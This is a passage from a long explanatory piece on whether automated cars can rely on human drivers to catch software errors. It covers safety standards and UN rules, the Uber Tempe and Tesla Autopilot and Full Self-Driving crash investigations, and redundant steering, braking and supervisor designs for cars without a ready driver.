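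Since UL 4600 covers vehicles that nobody supervises, a safety case written to it can't rely on a person watching the road. It may still depend on people in other ways, such as needing a technician to clean the car's sensors every night, but the developer then has to explain what happens when the technician forgets and give evidence that technicians usually remember.

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It succeeds ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report that built on *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), a white paper by eleven companies including BMW, Baidu and Intel. The companies wrote that the user must be in a fit state to take over, and that if the user ignores a request to do so, the car must perform a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. They also wanted developers to account for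 the after-effects of automation on the driver, including those that appear just after the person resumes driving. That principle would require a developer to account for the 40 seconds that Merat's drivers sometimes needed to regain stable control.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train it and the errors that remain after training. The engineers responsible for a neural network start from safety requirements that others have derived for the whole vehicle, and those requirements can contain a hidden assumption about the driver. Suppose the vehicle's designers allow a network to miss one pedestrian in a thousand because they expect the driver to see most of the people it misses. The network's engineers can meet that figure and document it thoroughly. But if the driver isn't looking, that miss rate is far too high, and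 the engineers won't see the problem in the network's test results.

### Credit for people in other industries

Chemical plants and refineries also rely on people to respond when equipment fails. For example, if a tank is overfilling, an alarm may sound in the control room so that an operator can close a valve. Safety engineers who follow IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process industries, usually credit this response with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most, so they assume the operator will fail at least one time in ten. One reason is that the alarm often runs through the plant's ordinary control system, and the standard doesn't let engineers claim more than a factor of ten for equipment that is not built as a safety system.

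Even this credit applies only if whatever caused the tank to overfill does not also disable the alarm, and if the operator has a clear instruction, training and enough time to respond. That time is commonly at least ten minutes, and longer if somebody has to walk to the valve.

A C2 rating gives a driver about the same credit as a plant operator, and C1 gives ten times as much, although the driver may have only a second or two to react. Giving drivers this much credit is partly justified, because a driver who feels the wheel pull to the left holds it straight almost without thinking, whereas an operator has to work out what an alarm means.

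Catching a silent mistake by driving software is more like the operator's task, because the driver has to recognise that something is wrong and then decide what to do. A developer who adopted the process industry's rule of thumb would assume that drivers miss at least 10% of these mistakes. To stay below the earlier target of one crash per 500,000 miles, the software could then make no more than one dangerous error per 50,000 miles. Even this assumption can be too generous, as the Volvo track experiment suggests. Only 72% of its drivers avoided the obstacle, a success rate that would be C3 on the ISO 26262 scale.

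Aviation shows that training does not remove the problem. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading of its angle to the airflow. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and promptly correct it with existing controls. This assumption helped to keep the hazard in a less severe category. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two airliners, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

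The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumption in a safety recommendation report in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the nose down as MCAS would. It had not simulated the sensor failure, which on the real flights also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of all these at once, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure when they estimate how pilots will respond.

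A carmaker can make the same mistake when it tests controllability. An engineer may inject a steering fault on a test track and find that nearly every driver corrects it. On the road, the electrical problem behind the fault might also blank the instrument display and sound several alarms. The test would not show how drivers respond to the failure with all its symptoms.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

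Most of these standards are voluntary. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 is not law in the United States or the European Union, although following it can help a manufacturer defend itself after a crash. Approval rules have more direct legal force. On 24 June 2026, the UN's world forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global approval rules for automated driving systems.

According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, countries voted on the same requirements under two separate treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, and they approved the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, also approved the rules, but that agreement has no mutual recognition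 of approvals. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into its national rules, and one that finds it can't must explain why in writing.

The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

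The UNECE rules require the automation to drive at least as safely as a competent human, but they contain fewer fixed tests than most vehicle regulations. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. UN News adds that auditors will check the safety management system and that the car must record safety-relevant data.

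The regulation separates automated driving features that need a fallback user, which correspond roughly to Level 3, from those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that the car must verify that this user is ready before handing over control. If the user is absent or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for a safe, controlled state. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain. Under that proposal, a manufacturer could not use the presence of someone in the driver's seat to justify a worse stopping place.

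The wording on readiness is already disputed. In late September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The amendments would count a user as suitably engaged only if the person is physically positioned to operate the controls, is looking at the areas that matter for driving and has responded appropriately to the handover. Being in position to drive would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel. The car would suspend any film or game it was playing as soon as the handover began, and strengthen its warnings if the person was slow to respond.

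The same group wants the car to give up control gradually as the user takes it, and to take back more if the car starts to behave unsafely. If too little time remains for a safe handover, the car would go directly to a mitigated risk condition. These changes would address several weaknesses found in takeover experiments, such as drivers pressing a key or touching the wheel before they understand the traffic. The proposals also show that the text countries adopted in June left room for disagreement about what counts as a ready user.

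The regulation doesn't apply to the Level 2 cars that UN Regulation 171 covers. According to the text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may permit the driver to disengage from driving.

### How much proof a claim about drivers needs

A developer who sells a system that needs constant supervision therefore may not tell drivers that they can stop watching. A developer following ISO 26262 also cannot count an absent driver as a safeguard. But none of these documents prohibits a human backstop. If a design depends on a driver's action, ISO 26262 requires the developer to specify that action, provide suitable controls for it, and check the controllability estimate when validating the finished vehicle.

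The standard is surprisingly lenient about the evidence. For a C2 rating, its guidance accepts a test in which 20 drivers meet the fault and all 20 handle it. Such a result supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of drivers would cope, which is slightly below the 90% in the definition of C2. The calculation takes the success rate p at which 20 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

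p²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.86

To show 90% with the same confidence, the developer must test 29 drivers without a failure, and to show 99%, the threshold for C1, it must test 299. According to the guidance, a test of that size may not be feasible, so a C1 rating usually depends on expert judgement. C1 may therefore have the least direct evidence behind it, even though it is the rating that relies most on the driver.

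Engineers' judgement may be good enough for a weak pull on the steering wheel of an ordinary car, because they have decades of experience with how drivers react. They have much less experience with people who have supervised nearly faultless software for months. The standards leave the developer to decide which drivers to test, how long they use the car beforehand and what they are doing when the fault occurs.

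The UN rules leave a similar decision open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the competent and careful driver is a general concept for comparison in a proposal for the accompanying guidance, and manufacturers would be expected to explain how they have defined and applied it. Two manufacturers could therefore choose different definitions of that driver and each defend its choice.

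## What has happened on the road when developers relied on a human?

Standards leave developers to judge how well people will supervise their cars, and crash investigators can sometimes check those judgements. They can use a car's data and cameras to establish what the software did, where the driver was looking and how many seconds remained before the crash. Their most detailed account is of a test car whose developer had hired and trained the person supervising it.

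### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was on a test route with one safety operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

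| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar, about 107 metres ahead, and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
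| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision with a bicycle and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently | Looking at the road |
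| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The car's sensors were working, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object as she walked steadily across several lanes. The software treated unknown objects as stationary, and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It might have predicted that a pedestrian would cross, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

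Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alert sounded when the delay began. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

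When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. A rough calculation suggests that if it had braked that hard immediately, with an assumed 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach that force, it would have hit Herzberg at about 19 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly its software could increase braking, so even without the delay, the speed at impact would have been roughly 30 to 35 mph.

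The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

### The safeguards around the operator

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

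Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was judging its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed course and found that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so the two systems could then run together.

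Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the change to put more cars on the road. The driver now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to touch the tablet. The driver also no longer had a colleague in the next seat who would notice if they used a phone.

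A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, even though Uber's checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had recently rewarded her for good performance.

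On her last trip, the operator's phone streamed a television show throughout. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. If she had done this on earlier trips, a reviewer would have seen it within a few minutes of footage.

Uber had also trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, whom the operators told investigators they met routinely. Uber had not built the software to expect such people, even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In practice, Uber relied on the operator to handle a common hazard but did not check that she was watching for it.

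### The probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that a state committee created in 2015 to oversee self-driving cars had met only twice.

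Later accounts sometimes change this order. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative legal study, says the NTSB found Uber's safety culture to be the most likely cause. The NTSB treated the safety culture as a contributing factor, although most of its analysis of the crash concerns Uber.

The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Only the operator received a criminal penalty, although the NTSB had found that the company's decisions contributed to the death.

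### Was the software or the supervision at fault?

*Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), by Jeff Kaufman, who worked at Google, Waymo's sister company, blames the software. Kaufman objects to the one-second wait, the lack of hard braking when a collision was unavoidable, and the discarding of an object's history. He also suspects that the software acted only on its most likely prediction, in which case it would have ignored even a 49% chance that a pedestrian would be in the way. If a developer needs to suppress braking because there are so many false alarms, he writes, "you are not ready to test on public roads".

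Koopman argues instead that a developer has to monitor its operators continually and act on what it finds. Developers test software to find its defects, he says, so banning imperfect software from public roads would amount to banning road testing. Any argument that the Volvo was safe enough to be on the road depended on an operator who would correct it, and people given that job can be expected to become complacent. Neither dismissing this operator nor fixing this software would prevent complacency in other operators, including those at other companies.

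He also rejects the defence that human drivers killed about 100 people in the United States on the same day. Ordinary American traffic kills one pedestrian roughly every 500 million miles, and test fleets drove far fewer miles than that. If testing were as safe as ordinary driving, he would expect no deaths at that stage.

Kaufman's account explains why a car with working sensors did almost nothing useful for more than five seconds. Uber's later simulation of the crash supports him. In it, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Koopman explains what Kaufman does not, which is why nobody in the car stopped it, and his explanation would have applied whatever mistake the software had made. A company could therefore have seen the danger in advance by checking its staffing and camera footage, without knowing how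 the software would fail.

Kaufman and Koopman disagree about how good software must be before a developer tests it in public. Kaufman focuses mainly on the software's error rate and Koopman on the operator's miss rate, and the crash rate depends on both. In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, Templeton repeats a rumour that Uber's cars needed an intervention every 13 miles. If each intervention had prevented a crash, an operator could have missed only about one in 38,000 and still met the earlier target of one crash per 500,000 miles. Most interventions probably prevent something far less serious, but Templeton still concludes that software this poor needed at least two alert operators. If the rumour was true, Uber's experience also shows that frequent errors do not necessarily keep an operator watching.

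Koopman's position is compatible with some of Kaufman's criticism. Koopman and Osyk require that the software fail in ways a supervisor can handle. Action suppression would be hard to defend under that requirement, because the software held back so that the operator could act but did not signal to her that it was doing so. A developer could accept that test software will make mistakes and still reject this design.

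Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber changed both the software and the supervision. It ended action suppression and allowed the software to increase braking four times as quickly. Uber reported no rise in false alarms at the new top speed of 25 mph. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor after an operator looked away for several seconds.

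### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Drivers who buy a Level 2 car don't get three weeks of training, and no employer reviews footage of them at the wheel. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles. It later widened the investigation to include how well Autopilot kept drivers engaged. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes.

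The agency set aside about half of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

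In more than half of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. Drivers in the Volvo track experiment had only three seconds once the lead car moved aside. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In the 111 accidental disengagements, the driver took over part of the driving without meaning to, which is a different problem, closer to the mode confusion in the Düsseldorf tests.

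Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autopilot's steering feature on unsuitable roads, and suspended drivers' use of the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. It also questioned why drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a news report from September, mentions the recall and two newer investigations but no result from this review.

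### The Full Self-Driving investigations

The newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes. One began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The other began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights.

| Investigation | Cars covered | Events counted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
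| Poor visibility | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations | 2.88 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured | Opened as a preliminary evaluation |

An engineering analysis is the more advanced stage of an investigation and can lead to a recall. In September 2026, Claims Journal reported no conclusion from either investigation.

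Six of the traffic-violation reports describe a Tesla running a red light and colliding with another vehicle, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Four of those collisions injured people. A supervising driver can normally see a red light as well as the car can, so if these reports are accurate, the driver failed to correct the software in each case. The reports do not show whether the driver was looking away, or saw the light and expected the car to stop.

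Poor visibility, like the low sun in the earlier glare example, can affect both the driver and the software, since Tesla's system relies on cameras. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car detects when glare, dust or something else in the air reduces its view, and whether it warns the driver appropriately. Without a warning, the driver has to notice that the cameras aren't working properly while struggling to see the road.

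These counts can justify an investigation, but judging how dangerous the system is also requires knowing how many miles were driven with Full Self-Driving on. Fourteen crashes over 100 million miles would be about one per seven million miles, while 14 over five billion would be about one per 357 million. The number of cars with the system isn't a substitute for mileage, because owners may not use it. Investigators would also need to know what kinds of road the cars were driven on and how many crashes went unreported.

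Even mileage figures can mislead when the cars or drivers being compared differ. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses a claim that supervised automation is about seven times safer than the average driver. It notes that the average includes many older cars without safety technology, and that published comparisons generally do not match similar cars or drivers. A new Tesla has emergency braking whether or not its owner uses Full Self-Driving, so some of the difference may not come from supervised automation.

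Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that partial automation is a convenience feature that does not contribute to safety, and that the documented safety gains come from other technology. Tesla's crash counts cannot support so strong a claim, because they do not show how often the same drivers would have crashed without the automation.

### How a jury divided responsibility

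A court has to decide who pays for a crash even if nobody knows the overall crash rate. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The impact killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

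McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking for the obstacle. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the outcome.

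The jury therefore rejected the idea that a driver's failure to supervise a car relieves its maker of all responsibility. The 33% is a share of legal responsibility that jurors assigned on the evidence in one case, not a measurement of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash. In 2023, a California jury had sided with Tesla in a trial over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

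### When the driver overrides the car

McGee's foot on the accelerator illustrates a difficulty with any human backstop. People can correct the software only if the car lets them override it by steering, braking or accelerating. That also lets them override it by pressing the wrong pedal or intervening when the software was right.

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported the following month that the driver had overridden the system. NHTSA was also investigating.

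If the driver's input caused the fatal crash, the software might have completed the trip safely without a human backstop. The earlier crash-rate formula leaves out such crashes, so a developer who relies on a driver has to count them separately.

An override alone does not show that the driver was wrong. A driver may override the software because it has already made a mistake, and then correct that mistake badly. Investigators need to know what the car was doing just before the override, what the driver did, and whether the car would have stayed on the road without the override.

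### Asleep at the wheel

Some drivers may not be able to intervene at all. On 10 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, complained to the US transportation secretary about drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal reports that he cited 43 videos of such drivers identified by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or with drivers using sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

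The videos suggest that sleeping drivers can sometimes get past the car's monitoring, at least for a while. They cannot show how often this happens, because people record and share only some cases, and a driver in a video may only be pretending to sleep. Tesla says drivers must be fully attentive.

A month later, on 13 October, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends cautions that nobody had independently confirmed that the system was active at impact. The driver's first account of the Katy crash left out the override, which is another reason to wait for the car's data.

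If the Fairfield driver's account is correct, the software failed to recognize that the road was closed, and the monitoring did not keep him awake. Investigators would still have to find out how long he had been asleep, whether the car had tried to wake him, and whether it had begun to slow down or stop.

### The rescues that nobody counts

All these cases became public because something went wrong. When a driver brakes because the car is about to run a red light, there is usually no police report, insurance claim or news story. Crashes are therefore much easier to find than successful rescues, and a collection of crashes makes the human backstop look worse than it is.

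The number of crashes alone isn't enough to work out how often drivers miss the software's errors. If investigators find ten crashes in which the driver failed to correct the software, it may have made 1,000 dangerous errors, of which drivers caught 990, or only 20, of which drivers caught ten. In the first case, the miss rate is 1%, and the developer should probably work on the software's errors. In the second, it is 50%, and the drivers barely work as a backup.

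Crash records are incomplete too. When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it noted that the automatic reports Tesla received were mostly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. Only about 18% of police-reported crashes in the US set off airbags, so Tesla could miss many less serious ones.

Developers can record some of the human interventions that prevent crashes and so never appear in crash statistics. When an Uber operator took control, a tablet offered one button marked "Critical" for situations that might have been dangerous and another for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. These records depended on the operator's judgement and could not include errors that nobody noticed. Koopman warns that if a company treats the number of takeovers as a measure of success, operators may take chances in uncertain situations to keep the number low.

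*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends recording near misses, harsh braking, moves into gaps that are too small, and late manoeuvres that force other people to react. These records would capture many errors that end without a collision, including some that neither the driver nor the software corrected.

The MIT study of Tesla drivers sampled disengagements, so its bias is the opposite of that in the crash files. Combining its 8,729 tricky situations with NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes would not give a miss rate either, because the two sets come from different drivers, roads and years.

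## What must the car do for itself when nobody is ready to take over?

A developer who can't show that drivers catch enough of the software's errors can design a car that doesn't rely on drivers. The car then has to cope with its own failures, including mechanical and electrical ones that a driver would once have handled.

Much of the electronics in an ordinary car is fail-safe, meaning that it switches off or stops in a harmless state after a fault. If the power steering motor starts pushing the wrong way, its controller cuts the current. This is safe only if somebody is there to turn the steering wheel, which is heavier without the motor. If nobody is, a car travelling at 100 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 metres will be a metre off its path just over a second after it stops turning.

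A car with nobody ready at the wheel therefore needs fail-operational steering, which keeps working after a fault at least long enough for the car to reach safety. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, describes the car industry as moving from fail-safe to fail-operational systems. Aircraft already have fail-operational systems, but carmakers can't simply copy the designs, mainly because of the cost. However, a car can usually reach a safe state faster and more easily than an aircraft, so Schorn considers it enough to tolerate one fault at a time.

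### Brakes, steering and power

Waymo's robotaxis have two braking systems, and either can stop the car if the other fails, according to *Waymo's Backup Systems*, a page from Waymo's Let's Talk Self-Driving information campaign. The steering has two drive motors with separate controllers and power supplies, and either motor can steer the car alone.

The two motors have to have separate power supplies because a short circuit in a shared supply could disable both. For the same reason, an engineer would avoid running both motors' cables through one connector, where a single leak could corrode both.

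Some parts can't have a backup. Both steering motors turn the same front wheels, so a burst tyre affects the car whichever motor is steering. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* assumes that designers can make most of the vehicle fault-tolerant, but not its tyres. The driving software has to handle a burst tyre by adjusting the car's steering and braking.

### Finding the faulty channel

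A second steering motor doesn't help if the first is still pushing the wrong way. Engineers therefore try to make each steering channel fail silent, meaning it stops sending commands when it develops a fault. One way is to put two processors in each channel and have both calculate the same steering angle. If their results differ, the channel shuts itself off and the other channel steers. The car needs four processors because a mismatch between two processors shows that something is wrong but not which one is right.

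Another way is to have three channels vote. If two calculate a steering angle of 2 degrees and the third calculates 14, the car uses 2. The faulty channel can keep sending wrong answers without affecting the steering. But the part that counts the votes can also fail, so engineers may have to duplicate it.

The car also has to switch to its backup channel quickly. Schorn built a laboratory version of a fail-operational computer, introduced faults and measured how long the backup took to start working. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost three metres for every tenth of a second the switch takes.

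### Computers and sensors

Waymo has described at least two ways of backing up the computer. In one, from *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car* (2016), a second computer's only job was to monitor the first and, if the first went offline, to pull over or stop the car, and it could avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection.

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the newer computer design to "two independent engines". Both halves normally run full workloads in parallel, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. A fault is less likely to go unnoticed in a half that is always working than in an idle spare. However, the vehicle's liquid cooling system serves this computer, so the designers have to make sure a leaking hose can't overheat both halves.

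Duplicating a sensor protects the car if one unit breaks, but a second identical camera is little help in thick fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why its cars combine three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which gives the shape of the surroundings. Cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. None can do everything the others do, so a car that loses one kind may be able to pull over but not finish its trip.

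Waymo also lists two units that measure the car's motion and check each other, and independent collision-avoidance systems that can brake if the main system does not respond. The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe had its own system that could have served as this backup, but it was off.

These descriptions come from the company itself and don't include failure rates. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* similarly criticized earlier safety reports from Waymo and General Motors for giving little detail on how the cars resolve disagreements between duplicated channels.

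### What a second channel is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a second channel can help. Each of two computing channels fails once in 10,000 hours, and either can control the car alone. After the first failure, the car needs ten seconds to stop. It loses control only if the second channel also fails within those ten seconds. Either channel can fail first, so the rate is:

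2 × (1/10,000 per hour) × (1/10,000 per hour) × (10/3,600 hours) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

This works out to roughly six double failures in 100 billion hours. The hardware target for ASIL D, the strictest safety grade, is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so the design's failure rate is nearly 200 times lower than the target.

But the calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures disable both at once, for example through a shared connector, the car loses both channels once in a million hours, a hundred times the ASIL D target rate. The car can meet the target only if no more than one channel failure in 10,000 disables both.

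Better components alone may not be enough. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable but 1% of failures still affect both, the car loses both once in ten million hours, which is still ten times too often. The developer would do better to look for what the channels share, such as a coolant pump, a power cable or a software update.

A large fleet would soon drive 200 million miles, which takes ten million hours at an average of 20 mph. With this hypothetical design, the fleet would lose both channels about ten times over that distance. If the design met the ASIL D target, the fleet would have a one in ten chance of losing them even once.

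The calculation also assumes that the car detects the first failure immediately. Suppose the second channel is an idle spare that the car tests only once every ten hours of driving. A failure in the spare would go unnoticed for five hours on average, so there would be a one in 2,000 chance that the spare had already failed when the main channel failed. The car would lose both channels once in 20 million hours, five times the target rate, even if the failures had no shared cause. Frequent testing fixes this, and according to Waymo's 2016 account, its cars ran thousands of checks every second.

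### Two healthy computers, one wrong answer

None of these backups helps if the hardware works but the software responds wrongly to the road. Fox News reported in August 2026 that Waymo had recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles after robotaxis drove into closed motorway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area because of how the software handled changed road conditions. A second computer running the same software would probably have made the same mistake.

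A developer could write different software for each channel. Even if the two programs made different mistakes, which the experiment with 27 missile programs gives reason to doubt, the car would have to choose between them when they disagreed. Voting works well for a quantity with one right answer, like the speed of a wheel, but two good driving programs may plan different routes around a stopped lorry, one to the left and one to the right, and the average of those routes would hit it. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* adds that a second complex channel doesn't solve the original problem of safety assurance, because engineers would then have two programs whose safety they couldn't establish.

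### A simpler program that can brake

A more promising design pairs the complex driving program with a much simpler checker that can overrule it. Koopman and Michael Wagner described it in 2016 in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. The checker compares the driving program's output with limits that engineers can specify in advance, such as a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. If the output breaks a limit, the checker stops the program from controlling the car.

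This lets engineers concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker. They can't determine what a large neural network will do in every situation by reading through it, but they may be able to do this for a short program that compares distances and speeds. The checker then has to meet the strictest ASIL, while the driving program can meet a lower one.

Once the checker has shut out the driving program, something else has to bring the car to a stop. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* therefore divides the supervisor into two parts. One looks for serious errors in the main channel and decides when to take over. The other is a basic driving program that can carry out a few safety manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. This program runs all the time, so it already has a picture of the road when it takes control.

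The supervisor checks whether the main channel is working properly by reading its error reports and comparing the path it planned with the path the car follows. It also estimates the risk over the next few seconds from its own observations of the road. If the estimated risk stays below a set limit, the main channel keeps driving. If another driver swerves and pushes the risk above the limit, the main channel should respond first, and the supervisor takes over only if the main channel doesn't.

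In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) narrow the idea to a checker that looks only for obstacles ahead, a design also known as Perception Simplex. They argue that nobody has yet built a simple backup that can do everything an automated car needs without reproducing most of the original software. A backup that only has to avoid collisions can be much simpler.

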